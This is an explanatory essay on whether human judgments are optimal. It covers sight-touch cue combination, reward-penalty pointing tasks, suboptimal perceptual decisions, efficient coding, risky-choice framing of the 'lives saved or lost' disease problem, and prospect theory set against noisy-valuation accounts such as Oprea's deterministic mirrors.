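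Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus* describes a later cross-cultural study in which people made accurate predictions about pharaohs' reigns but underestimated quantities to do with the buses they used themselves. Australians predicting for Beijing's buses, which they did not know, guessed too high. Familiarity alone evidently does not give people an accurate prior. The researchers suggest that people can work out a plausible reign from what they know of human lives and modern monarchs, but cannot estimate figures for buses in this way. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested by predicting in advance which other familiar quantities people will get wrong.

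## Seeing and moving: where people come close to the optimum

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from public records, but they had to assume how people come across a partial figure. Researchers who study seeing and moving can assume less, because they control the evidence a participant receives and can measure its noise. They compare people with an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who makes the best possible use of the same noisy signals. Even an ideal observer makes mistakes, because no method can recover information that the signals don't contain.

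### Combining sight and touch

Suppose someone can both see and feel an object and wants to judge its height. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error. The variance of an estimate, the square of its standard deviation, measures how widely those errors scatter. If sight gets a weight of w and touch gets 1 − w, and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

w² × (variance of sight) + (1 − w)² × (variance of touch)

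This is smallest when

w = (1 / variance of sight) / (1 / variance of sight + 1 / variance of touch)

Each sense should therefore get a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. If the errors are normally distributed and all heights are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the same weights.

Suppose that sight indicates 57 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and touch indicates 52 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The inverse variances are 1/4 and 1/16, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The best estimate is 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 52 = 56 mm, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm, lower than for sight alone. Weighting the two senses equally would give a standard deviation of 2.2 mm, higher than using sight alone. In dim light the standard deviation of sight might rise to 8 mm. The weights would then swap, and the best estimate would be 53 mm.

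In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people follow this rule. Four people judged the height of a bar about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a pattern of dots through stereo glasses and felt it through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

Ernst and Banks first measured how small a difference in height people could detect with one sense at a time. By touch it was about 8.5% of the bar's height. By sight it was 4% with no scatter and 20% with the most. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so they determine how much people should rely on sight when they use both senses:

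- With no scatter, 0.085² / (0.085² + 0.04²), or 82%
- With the most scatter, 0.085² / (0.085² + 0.2²), or 15%

The participants then saw and felt the bar together, and none noticed that the researchers had made the two heights differ by up to 6 mm. As the dots became more scattered, the height they perceived moved from the seen height towards the felt one, roughly as predicted. They also detected smaller differences in height with both senses than with either alone. The amount of scatter changed unpredictably between trials, so they must have adjusted the weights during the one second they saw each bar.

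Ernst and Banks derived the weights from separate measurements, so they did not choose their assumptions to fit the results. The rule can also explain why sight dominates touch in some tasks but not others, because sight should dominate only where it is much more precise. In a 1964 experiment, people who grasped a square while seeing it through a distorting lens perceived almost exactly the rectangle they saw. But when people judge how rough a surface is, sight and touch count about equally.

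Following the rule need not involve any calculation. Ernst and Banks suggested that a clear signal produces a sharp peak of activity across a group of neurons, and a noisy signal produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the two patterns, the result peaks nearer the sharper one. This would avoid the regress problem in resource rationality.

### Aiming between a reward and a penalty

In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy extended the comparison to movement. Participants had to touch a screen quickly. They won points for hitting one circle, lost points for hitting another that overlapped it, and got both results if they hit the overlap. Fast movements scatter around the point people aim at, so aiming slightly away from the penalty circle can raise the average score.

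Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, calculated how many points one of these participants could expect from each of four aim points. In this example, hitting the reward circle wins 100 points and hitting the penalty circle loses 100.

| Aim point | Hits reward only | Hits both | Hits penalty only | Average points | Share of the best |
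|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the reward circle | 86% | 7% | 2% | 84 | 95% |
| A little away from the penalty | 88% | 3% | 0% | 88 | 100% |
| Further away | 85% | 1% | 0% | 85 | 97% |
| Further still | 63% | 0% | 0% | 63 | 72% |

The last column is called efficiency. To judge a participant, researchers simulate a player with the same scatter who always chooses the best aim point. The simulated player's earnings vary by luck, and a participant whose earnings fall within the range of these simulated earnings counts as indistinguishable from optimal. A participant who always chose the third aim point in the table would pass this test, but one who always chose the fourth would fail.

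Trommershäuser and colleagues reported that their participants' performance was often indistinguishable from optimal. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) made the value of a target fall as time passed, so people had to trade speed against accuracy, and the performance of 13 of their 16 participants was indistinguishable from optimal on a similar test. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* reports that when the best aim point moved by 1 mm, adults moved their aim by an average of 0.97 mm.

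### The same gambles on paper

Each aim point is a gamble, such as an 88% chance of winning 100 points. People seem to choose well among these gambles, although they break the rules of expected utility in well-documented ways when they choose among written ones. Jarvstad (2012) remarks in *The optimality of perception and cognition* that, if the difference is real, our ancestors were much better at choosing where to step on a rocky ridge than which prey to hunt.

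Pointing experiments, like Edwards's poker-chip studies, let people practise and learn from feedback, which written questions rarely do. Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, therefore gave the same people the same gambles in two forms. In one they read the chance of winning, and in the other winning depended on hitting a target. People took more risks in the movement task.

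To find out why, the researchers used 120 pairs of gambles to estimate how each person valued money and how much weight they gave to probabilities. They found no consistent difference between the tasks in how people valued money. On paper, people gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as in earlier research, but in the movement task they did the opposite. According to *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions*, participants in both tasks also broke the independence axiom of expected utility, which holds that mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion should not change which of the two a person prefers.

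Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, matched the tasks more closely. According to the blog idiolect (2015), participants first practised aiming at targets and doing mental arithmetic, while the researchers recorded how often they succeeded at each level of difficulty. Participants also picked out targets and sums at which they thought they had a given chance of success, such as 50% or 75%. They then chose between pairs of targets or pairs of sums that offered different rewards, and between written gambles with matching probabilities.

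People chose the option with the higher expected reward about equally often in all three tasks, and more often when a wrong choice would cost them more. A person's score on one task predicted their score on another better than the average score on that other task did. Like Wu, Delgado and Maloney, the researchers found opposite errors with small probabilities, but the difference largely disappeared when they used the success rates people believed they had instead of their real ones. For example, someone who hits a target 20% of the time but expects to hit it 10% of the time will seem to give a 20% chance too little weight.

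This explains why the two kinds of task seem to produce opposite errors, but it does not make the choices in the movement task correct. A person who underestimates their own accuracy still turns down good gambles, though they may be choosing sensibly given that mistaken belief.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how researchers score performance. Suppose someone can take £3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of £4,000, which is worth £3,200 on average. Always taking the £3,000 earns 94% of the possible average, almost the same efficiency as aiming at the centre of the reward circle in the table. Researchers who study written gambles rarely calculate this figure. They check whether answers to related questions contradict one another, so choices that sacrifice little on average can still count as evidence of irrationality. When Jarvstad applied both standards to the same data, people did well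 in every task by the standard of the movement studies and rather poorly in every task by the standard of the written studies.

The generous standard is fair only if participants could not have been more precise, because the simulated player in a pointing experiment has the participant's own scatter. Gepshtein and colleagues found in 2007 that people moved faster towards near targets than towards far ones, although the time limit was the same for both. They gave up precision for no benefit, and the comparison would miss this because the simulated player would be just as imprecise. Jarvstad and colleagues' 2014 experiments gave similar evidence. Their simulations also showed that the same behaviour can pass or fail the test depending on how difficult the task is.

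High efficiency also does not show that people know how much their own movements scatter. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* notes that the early pointing studies were not sensitive tests of this, because someone who misjudged their scatter could still aim near the right place.

People make clear mistakes in some other movement tasks. Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009), in *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, asked people to touch two targets in order within a fixed total time, and people divided the time badly between the two. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people made a quick movement out and back, and showing them the scatter of their own movements did not improve their choices.

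### Mistakes in perception

The evidence of poor performance extends to perception. In a 2018 review, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison described eight kinds of suboptimal decision. People misplace the boundary between "yes" and "no", trade speed against accuracy badly, report the wrong level of confidence, and sometimes give cues the wrong weights. Rahnev and Denison argued that researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build models that explain behaviour across many tasks.

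*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* makes a related distinction between following Bayes' rule imprecisely and using a cruder rule without error. Both lead people to do worse than the ideal observer. Many earlier researchers had compared only the optimal strategy with a heuristic, so when the optimal strategy fitted better, they called people optimal without testing for imprecision.

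Most of the experiments had also offered people only two possible answers. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One colour, chosen at random, filled 16 circles, and three others filled 11 each. People correctly identified the most common of the four colours 69% of the time. In other blocks, they saw the grid and then chose between the most common colour and one of the others.

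Someone who retained an impression of all four colours could simply compare the two on offer. Yeon and Rahnev calculated that such a person would be right 84% of the time. Someone who retained only the colour that seemed commonest would do worse. If that colour was the correct one, they would answer correctly. If it was one of the three wrong colours, there would be a one in three chance that it was also on offer, and they would choose it. Otherwise they would have to guess. Their accuracy would be about

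0.69 + 0.31 × (2/3) × (1/2) = 79%

The participants scored 78%. Yeon and Rahnev found much the same with six symbols and ten people who each completed 3,000 trials. Their participants scored 72%, while the predicted score was 77% for someone who used the whole impression and 70% for someone who used only its strongest part. These participants knew that a choice between two options was coming, so they had a reason to retain more. The experiments do not show whether they were unable to or did not find it worth the effort.

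### Blind to one's own noise

Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) propose in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* that people allow for noise in what they see or hear, but not for the noise they add when they combine several pieces of information. This might explain why people do well at perceptual tasks and badly at written ones.

They tested this within one task, which removes the usual differences between the two kinds of experiment. Participants saw eight striped patches and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. In one condition the patches were faint and so harder to see. In another they were clear but tilted by very different amounts, and so harder to average. Each change reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

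On half the trials, people got a cue that predicted the correct answer 75% of the time, in effect a base rate. An ideal observer relies more on the cue when the patches are harder to judge. People did this when the patches were faint, but when the tilts varied, they relied on the cue even less than when the task was easy.

Suppose someone's reading of the patches favours one answer and the cue favours the other. If the reading is right 90% of the time, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1, and the cue reduces them to 3 to 1, so the person should trust the reading. If it is right only 70% of the time, the odds start at 7 to 3 and the cue reduces them to about 0.8 to 1, so the person should follow the cue. Someone who thinks they are 90% accurate but is only 70% accurate will ignore the cue when they ought to follow it.

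Participants overrated their accuracy when the tilts varied. In another experiment, they could skip a judgement and take a 75% chance of being marked correct. They skipped less often when the tilts varied than when the patches were faint, although they made about as many mistakes in both conditions. They remained overconfident even though they learned after each judgement whether it was right. A Bayesian model that ignored the noise of averaging reproduced the results without any extra fitted parameters.

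This is a plausible reason for some neglect of base rates. People reading a description of an engineer must combine several hints about his character, and may not realise how unreliable their overall impression is. But the experiment does not show that this happens with written problems, and this reason can't explain the answers to Eddy's mammogram question, which states the test's accuracy.

People do not always deal well with faint images either. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that both autistic and non-autistic people placed the boundary between two answers further from the ideal when contrast was lower.

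### Efficient coding

The ideal observer has noisy signals but unlimited capacity to process them. Real nervous systems can send only a limited number of distinguishable signals, and efficient coding is the principle of devoting that capacity to the values that occur most often.

Suppose a system has ten signals for reporting a quantity between 0 and 100, and four times out of five the quantity lies between 40 and 60. If the signals are evenly spaced, each covers 10 units and the average error is 2.5 units. If six signals cover the range from 40 to 60 and four cover everything else, the average error falls to 0.8 within that range and rises to 5 outside it, which brings the overall average down to 1.7. But if the environment changes and most values lie above 60, this system will be less accurate than one with evenly spaced signals until it adapts.

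Summerfield and Tsetsos (2015), in *Do humans make good decisions?*, use this principle to explain mistakes in changing environments. They suggest that people respond more strongly to the values they expect than to surprising ones. The effect of a value can then depend on what came before it or appears beside it, which would not happen with an ideal observer. Someone averaging several patches, for example, would give an unusual one too little weight. This makes the average less accurate if every patch is reliable, but protects against an occasional faulty reading.

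Summerfield and Tsetsos point out that people's perceptual decisions depend on context in this way when the environment is variable or unstable, much as their economic choices do. On this view, perception looked close to optimal partly because experimenters had kept conditions stable. Economists have since applied efficient coding to how people perceive sums of money and probabilities.

A limit on signalling capacity, like the penalty for a mental step in the anchoring model, can explain almost any error if researchers choose it after seeing the results. The theory becomes testable when they control which values are common. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, did this in a task where people compared quantities of items. People adapted to the range of quantities they saw, but in the way the theory predicts if learning the details of each new environment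 takes effort. A model that assumed full adaptation described their behaviour less well.

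## Lives saved or lives lost: does the wording carry information?

People's choices can also change with how the options are worded. In the best-known demonstration (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), participants imagined that a country expected an unusual disease to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths. Mandel and Kapler (2018) give the wording and results in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*.

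| Wording | Sure programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 probability that 600 will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so the two sure programmes have the same result, and so do the two gambles. Yet 72% of participants chose the sure programme when it was described in lives saved, and only 22% did when it was described in lives lost. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have switched programmes if the wording had changed.

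Choosing differently when the same outcomes are described as lives lost rather than lives saved violates description invariance, the principle that people should make the same choice between the same outcomes, however they are described. Tversky later called the principle "normatively unassailable". The original explanation for the effect was prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses.

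The effect is reliable but usually smaller than in the 1981 study. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that it appeared in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points.

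Critics accept that the wording affects people's choices but doubt that this is irrational. Some argue that readers do not take the two versions to mean the same thing. Others argue that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of words, even when the versions are equivalent.

### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel points out that the two versions are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200. In everyday speech a number often sets a minimum, as when an employer asks for three years' experience. The sure programmes encourage this reading because they describe the fate of only some of the 600 people. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, whereas the gamble covers everyone.

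Suppose readers expect the true number to be 50 higher than the stated one. "200 people will be saved" then means about 250 survivors, and "400 people will die" means about 150. The gamble averages 200 survivors in both versions. Someone who wants as many survivors as possible should therefore choose the sure programme when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths, as most people did.

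*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes a 2014 test of this idea. People chose between programmes for 600 people in a war-torn region, then said how they had interpreted the number in the sure programme. 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The wording affected choices only among those who said "at least". In another condition, Mandel completed the descriptions, for example by adding that 400 people would not be saved. Only 24% then said "at least", and the effect of wording disappeared.

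Giving a reason for the number also changes how people read it. When Mandel explained that there were only 200 vaccines, 71% took "200 saved" to mean at most 200 and 64% took "400 die" to mean at least 400, which are consistent readings. Jou and colleagues had found in 1996 that the same explanation removed the effect of wording on choices.

People in the war-torn region experiment said what they took the number to mean only after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, avoided this problem by asking for estimates instead of choices. Participants read that it was either likely or unlikely that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die), and then estimated the exact number. If "half" means at least half, people told that half will likely survive should estimate more than 500 survivors,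 and people told that this is unlikely should estimate fewer. The estimates fitted this pattern in all three experiments, with about 2,100 participants in total. Participants who read "half" this way were no more likely to contradict themselves in other judgements, and in two of the experiments they were better with numbers, so the reading does not look like a mistake.

Adding the word "exactly" to the disease problem tests whether the framing effect comes from people reading its numbers as "at least". Mandel tried this with about 38 people in each group. With the original wording, 58% took the sure programme when it was described in lives saved and 26% when it was described in deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but the experiment was so small that the reduction could have been chance. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test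 with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also given a version with "exactly" to 250 students over two years of classes, and 63% took the sure programme for lives saved and 25% for deaths. That 38-point gap can hardly come from an "at least" reading, because the word "exactly" rules it out.

### Eighteen descriptions

Adding "exactly" makes the stated number precise but still leaves out the other outcome. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied whether each option's description gave only its good side, only its bad side, or both. With two options, that makes nine combinations about lives saved and nine about deaths, and 81 ways to compare one with the other. The classic comparison is mismatched because the sure programme is described only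 by its good side in one version and only by its bad side in the other.

DeKay and Dou gave a description +1 for mentioning only the good side, −1 for only the bad side and 0 for both. They predicted that people would lean towards the gamble according to

score of the gamble − score of the sure programme

In the classic problem, the gamble's score minus the sure option's score is 0 − 1 = −1 when the outcomes are described as lives saved and 0 − (−1) = +1 when they are described as deaths, so the deaths version should produce more gambling. If both options are described completely, every score is 0 and the wording should make no difference.

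The scores predicted choices well among 906 online participants and 521 students. But people still gambled more in the versions worded as deaths than the scores could explain, even when both options were fully described. However, only 97 people saw fully described options, and the sure option always came first.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the study with 1,697 people, who broadly resembled US adults but were more educated. This time 477 of them saw complete options, and the order varied. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table describes the options using the original disease problem.

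| What the descriptions mention | Chose the gamble, "saved" version | Chose the gamble, "die" version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic: one side of the sure option, both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Sure option: "400 will not be saved" or "200 will not die"; both sides of the gamble | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |
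| "200 saved" against a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved; "400 die" against a 1/3 chance that nobody dies | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |

An experimenter can reverse or triple the framing effect by choosing what to leave out of the descriptions. Complete descriptions reduced the effect from about 24 points to 10, but a difference of that size among 477 people is unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier studies that found no effect with complete descriptions usually had fewer than 100 participants, too few to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

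About 14 of the 24 points therefore depend on what the classic descriptions omit. The "at least" reading could explain those points, but so could the simpler idea that people prefer whichever option sounds better. The two ideas lead to identical predictions in DeKay's simplest models, so these choices cannot distinguish between them.

The other 10 points are harder to explain on Mandel's account. A defender could note that 24% of Mandel's participants still answered "at least" after reading a complete description, compared with 64% after an incomplete one. If only people who give that answer respond to the wording, a gap of 23.7 points should shrink to 24/64 of its size, or about 9 points, close to what DeKay found. But 200 saved and 400 not saved add up to all 600 people, so neither number can be higher, and anyone who reads them as minimums has misunderstood the description.

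DeKay's own explanation is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", though the original scores gave both −1. A score of −0.23 for the first phrase fitted the data best. A complete sure programme then averages (1 − 0.23) / 2, or about +0.39, in the lives-saved version. In the deaths version it averages −0.39, because "200 people will not die" sounds only slightly good. The gamble scores 0 in both, so the sure programme remains more attractive in the lives-saved version. DeKay made this adjustment after seeing the earlier models fail, but it also explained the two 2024 samples. It describes how people respond to the wording and does not make that response reasonable.

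### What a choice of words gives away

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued since 2006 that two descriptions can be logically equivalent yet give a listener different information. Speakers do not choose their words at random, so their wording can "leak" what they know or think. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence.

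People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and listeners know this implicitly. In one experiment, each participant poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and was then asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. In another experiment, people who reported a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention its successes rather than its failures if the team was strong. A manager who hears about successes is therefore right to think better of the team.

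A basketball study by Leong and colleagues shows that such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. People who read that a player "made 40% of shots" rated the player as more valuable than people who read "missed 60%". A second group estimated how well typical players shoot, and those who read "made" gave lower figures. A third group read both of the player's percentages, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. Without having seen the one-sided wording, they valued the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". People who knew basketball well, and so did not need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect, but they were as sensitive as anyone else to the wording of a medical treatment's results.

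This is strong evidence that responding to wording can be sensible when someone evaluates a single thing. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not shown the same for the disease problem. Both options in that problem use the same kind of wording, so responding to talk of lives saved would be sensible only if it gave the listener information that favours the sure programme over the gamble.

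In the classic lives-saved version, the speaker mentions only the good side of the sure programme but both sides of the gamble, which a listener could take as a recommendation of the sure programme. That might account for some of the 14 points that disappear in DeKay's results when the descriptions are complete. It is less likely to account for the 10 that remain, since the speaker then mentions both sides of both programmes. To test the idea, researchers could ask people who favour one programme to describe both, and see what they leave out.

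### Do people have stable preferences?

DeKay's figures do not support the conclusion some psychologists and economists draw from framing effects, that people have no stable preferences and construct them from whatever description they receive. With complete descriptions, people chose the sure option 75% of the time in one version and 65% in the other. Different people saw each version, so these averages could hide individuals who would have switched in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. McKenzie and colleagues gave both versions of a disease problem to the same people. About 20% chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths. The share choosing the sure programme fell by only 16 points, from 71% to 55%, so about 4% must have switched the other way and roughly three quarters chose consistently. That may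 overstate their consistency, because they could remember their first answer, and the analysis included only the 53% who passed a difficult comprehension question.

McKenzie and colleagues question whether people who do switch make a mistake in either choice. Violating description invariance shows that someone has chosen badly only if one option was better for them. Expected utility theory assumes that people can rank any two options. But a person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which they would stop wanting it. Someone may likewise care about guaranteeing some survivors and about giving everyone a chance, without having decided which matters more. Being undecided differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would change programmes to save one more life, while an undecided person might still be undecided. In the classic problem, even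 someone who can rank any two options may be indifferent, because every programme saves 200 people on average.

This justifies the individual choices but does not explain why the wording pushes so many undecided people in the same direction. It also means that whoever writes the description can decide for them.

Kahneman believed that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked such people whether the two versions of the disease problem deserved the same answer, and 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said yes. McKenzie and colleagues gave participants arguments on both sides, much as Slovic and Tversky had suggested for testing whether a norm is sound, but the arguments hardly changed anyone's view. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), participants rated answering the two versions differently at 0.4 on average. Those who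 had answered differently rated it 1.3 and the others 0.1, so some may have been defending their own answers.

Careless thinking does not seem to explain who is affected by the wording either. Mandel and Kapler tested 190 students and 316 online participants, and neither enjoyment of effortful thinking nor scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted who would be affected. But each person saw only one version, so even a careful thinker had no inconsistency to notice.

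Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1984 that inconsistent attitudes to risk can do harm when choices combine. Suppose someone prefers a sure $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also prefers a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is a genuine error, but doubt that people often meet such pairs of choices outside the laboratory.

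## Choosing between gambles: strange preferences or imprecise thinking?

Playing safe with gains and gambling with losses is part of a larger pattern that Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979 as prospect theory. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls their article the most cited in the history of economics. Economists have often read the theory as describing unusual preferences, such as a special dislike of losing. A newer view is that many of these choices come from rough estimates of what a gamble is worth.

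### Values and weights

Prospect theory changes expected utility in two places. It values gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of total wealth. It also replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, then has the value

w(p) × v(x)

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated both functions for their typical participant:

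v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

For losses, 0.69 replaces 0.61 in the weighting function. The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The weighting function gives a 10% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.19, and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.71.

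A 10% chance of winning $25 pays $2.50 on average. The value of $25 is 25^0.88, or 17.0, and the weight for a 10% chance is 0.186, so the gamble has a value of about 3.17. A sure $3.70 has the same value, so someone with these functions would rather have the gamble than $3 in cash. The same calculation for four gambles gives what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern.

| Gamble | Average result | Equivalent sure amount | Attitude to risk |
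|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | +$2.50 | +$3.70 | Seeks it |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | +$22.50 | +$17.00 | Avoids it |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 | Avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 | Seeks it |

The first and third rows could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. With these functions, a person would accept a 50-50 gamble that risks losing $10 only if they could win at least $27.

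The weights also explain the common ratio effect, a reversal of preference that expected utility can't accommodate. In a 1979 study, 80% of participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which leaves the order of their expected utilities unchanged. In prospect theory, lowering the probability from 100% to 80% cuts its weight from 1 to 0.61, while lowering it from 25% to 20% cuts the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26.

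These results have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages the 1979 questions, changing only the currencies and amounts. They replicated 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts that the theory is based on, though the effects were often smaller than in 1979. Like the original participants, theirs answered hypothetical questions, so the study establishes the pattern of answers but does not explain it.

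### Amounts seen through noise

Refusing small, favourable bets is odd if people maximise expected utility. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that someone who does so, and who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. The usual explanation for refusing small bets is loss aversion. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, by Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021), proposes instead that people want only to win as much as possible on average but have an imprecise sense of the amounts.

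Suppose that someone can take C dollars for certain or a chance p of winning X dollars. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The person registers the logarithm of each amount with a random error, whose standard deviation is ν.
2. The logarithms of the amounts the person usually meets centre on μ, with a standard deviation of σ.
3. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of a logarithm is μ + β × (registered value − μ), where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²). Because β is below 1, the estimate moves towards what is usual.
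4. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels μ. On average, the logarithms of X and C seem only β times as far apart as they are, so X seems (X/C)^β times as large as C.
5. The person takes the gamble if p × (X/C)^β is greater than 1, which means that X/C must exceed (1/p)^(1/β).

The caution arises at the fourth step, which includes no penalty for risk. If the usual amounts vary twice as widely as the noise, β is 0.8. An even chance of winning twice the sure amount is a fair bet, but the prize seems only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as large as the sure amount. Half of 1.74 is 0.87, which is less than 1, so the person refuses. The person usually takes a sure $10 over an even chance of $22, although the gamble is worth $11 on average. The prize has to reach about $23.80 before the gamble looks as good as the sure $10.

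The model also accounts for the randomness in people's choices, since the amounts they register vary from one occasion to the next. It implies that only the ratio of the two amounts matters. Khaw and colleagues gave 20 people many choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one, and raising both amounts in proportion made little difference to how often people gambled.

Similar noise in the perception of probabilities would produce something like the weighting function. Suppose people register the logarithm of the odds, expect even odds and again have a β of 0.8. They would then treat 10% as about 15% and 90% as about 85%, and so overvalue long shots and undervalue near certainties.

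People don't misread "$22", so the noise would have to lie in their sense of how much $22 is, and it should then depend on experience. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested this in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022) by changing the range of amounts that people had recently seen. If people code values efficiently, with the most precision for the most common ones, those who see a narrow range should distinguish amounts within it more finely. People's choices were more sensitive to the payoffs they had seen most often, and in a separate task they were faster and more accurate at comparing numbers they had seen often. In a second experiment, Frydman and Jin made large payoffs more common, and people gambled more.

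The last result is a problem for the view that willingness to take risks is a fixed taste, because a fixed taste should not depend on which gambles people saw earlier. But the result does not show that noise accounts for all caution, since someone may perceive amounts imprecisely and also dislike risk.

### Lotteries without risk

An experiment can separate people's taste for risk from their difficulty with valuation by removing the risk while keeping the valuation difficult. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) did this with sets of 100 imaginary boxes of money. For a 90% chance of $25, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50, for certain. Valuing the mirror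 at anything other than $22.50 is therefore a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

The main experiment had 184 online participants. For each set of boxes, they chose between the boxes and a sure amount of cash that rose by $1 a row, and the row where they switched to the cash showed what the boxes were worth to them. Everyone valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors in random order. One participant in five received the outcome of a randomly chosen row.

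The lotteries and the mirrors both produced the usual fourfold pattern, which by Oprea's measure was 97% as strong in the mirrors. Participants valued the mirrors as if they were weighting probabilities, although the mirrors involved none. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. In the loss-aversion tasks, half the boxes contained a loss of $10 and the other half a gain, and participants chose how large the gain had to be for them to accept. With a gain of $14, the mirror pays (14 − 10) / 2, or $2, for certain, yet many people required a larger gain.

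People whose valuations of mirrors erred more in the direction prospect theory predicts also valued lotteries further from expected value in that direction (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, though Oprea thinks everybody should if it comes from tastes for risk. Three quarters said they had used the same or similar strategies in both.

The difficulty did not seem to come from the arithmetic. Oprea repeated the experiment with 4 boxes instead of 100, which made the sums much easier, and the results hardly changed. Asking people to name a value instead of using the list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. A group of students with stakes five times as high showed a weaker pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, and loss aversion was 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

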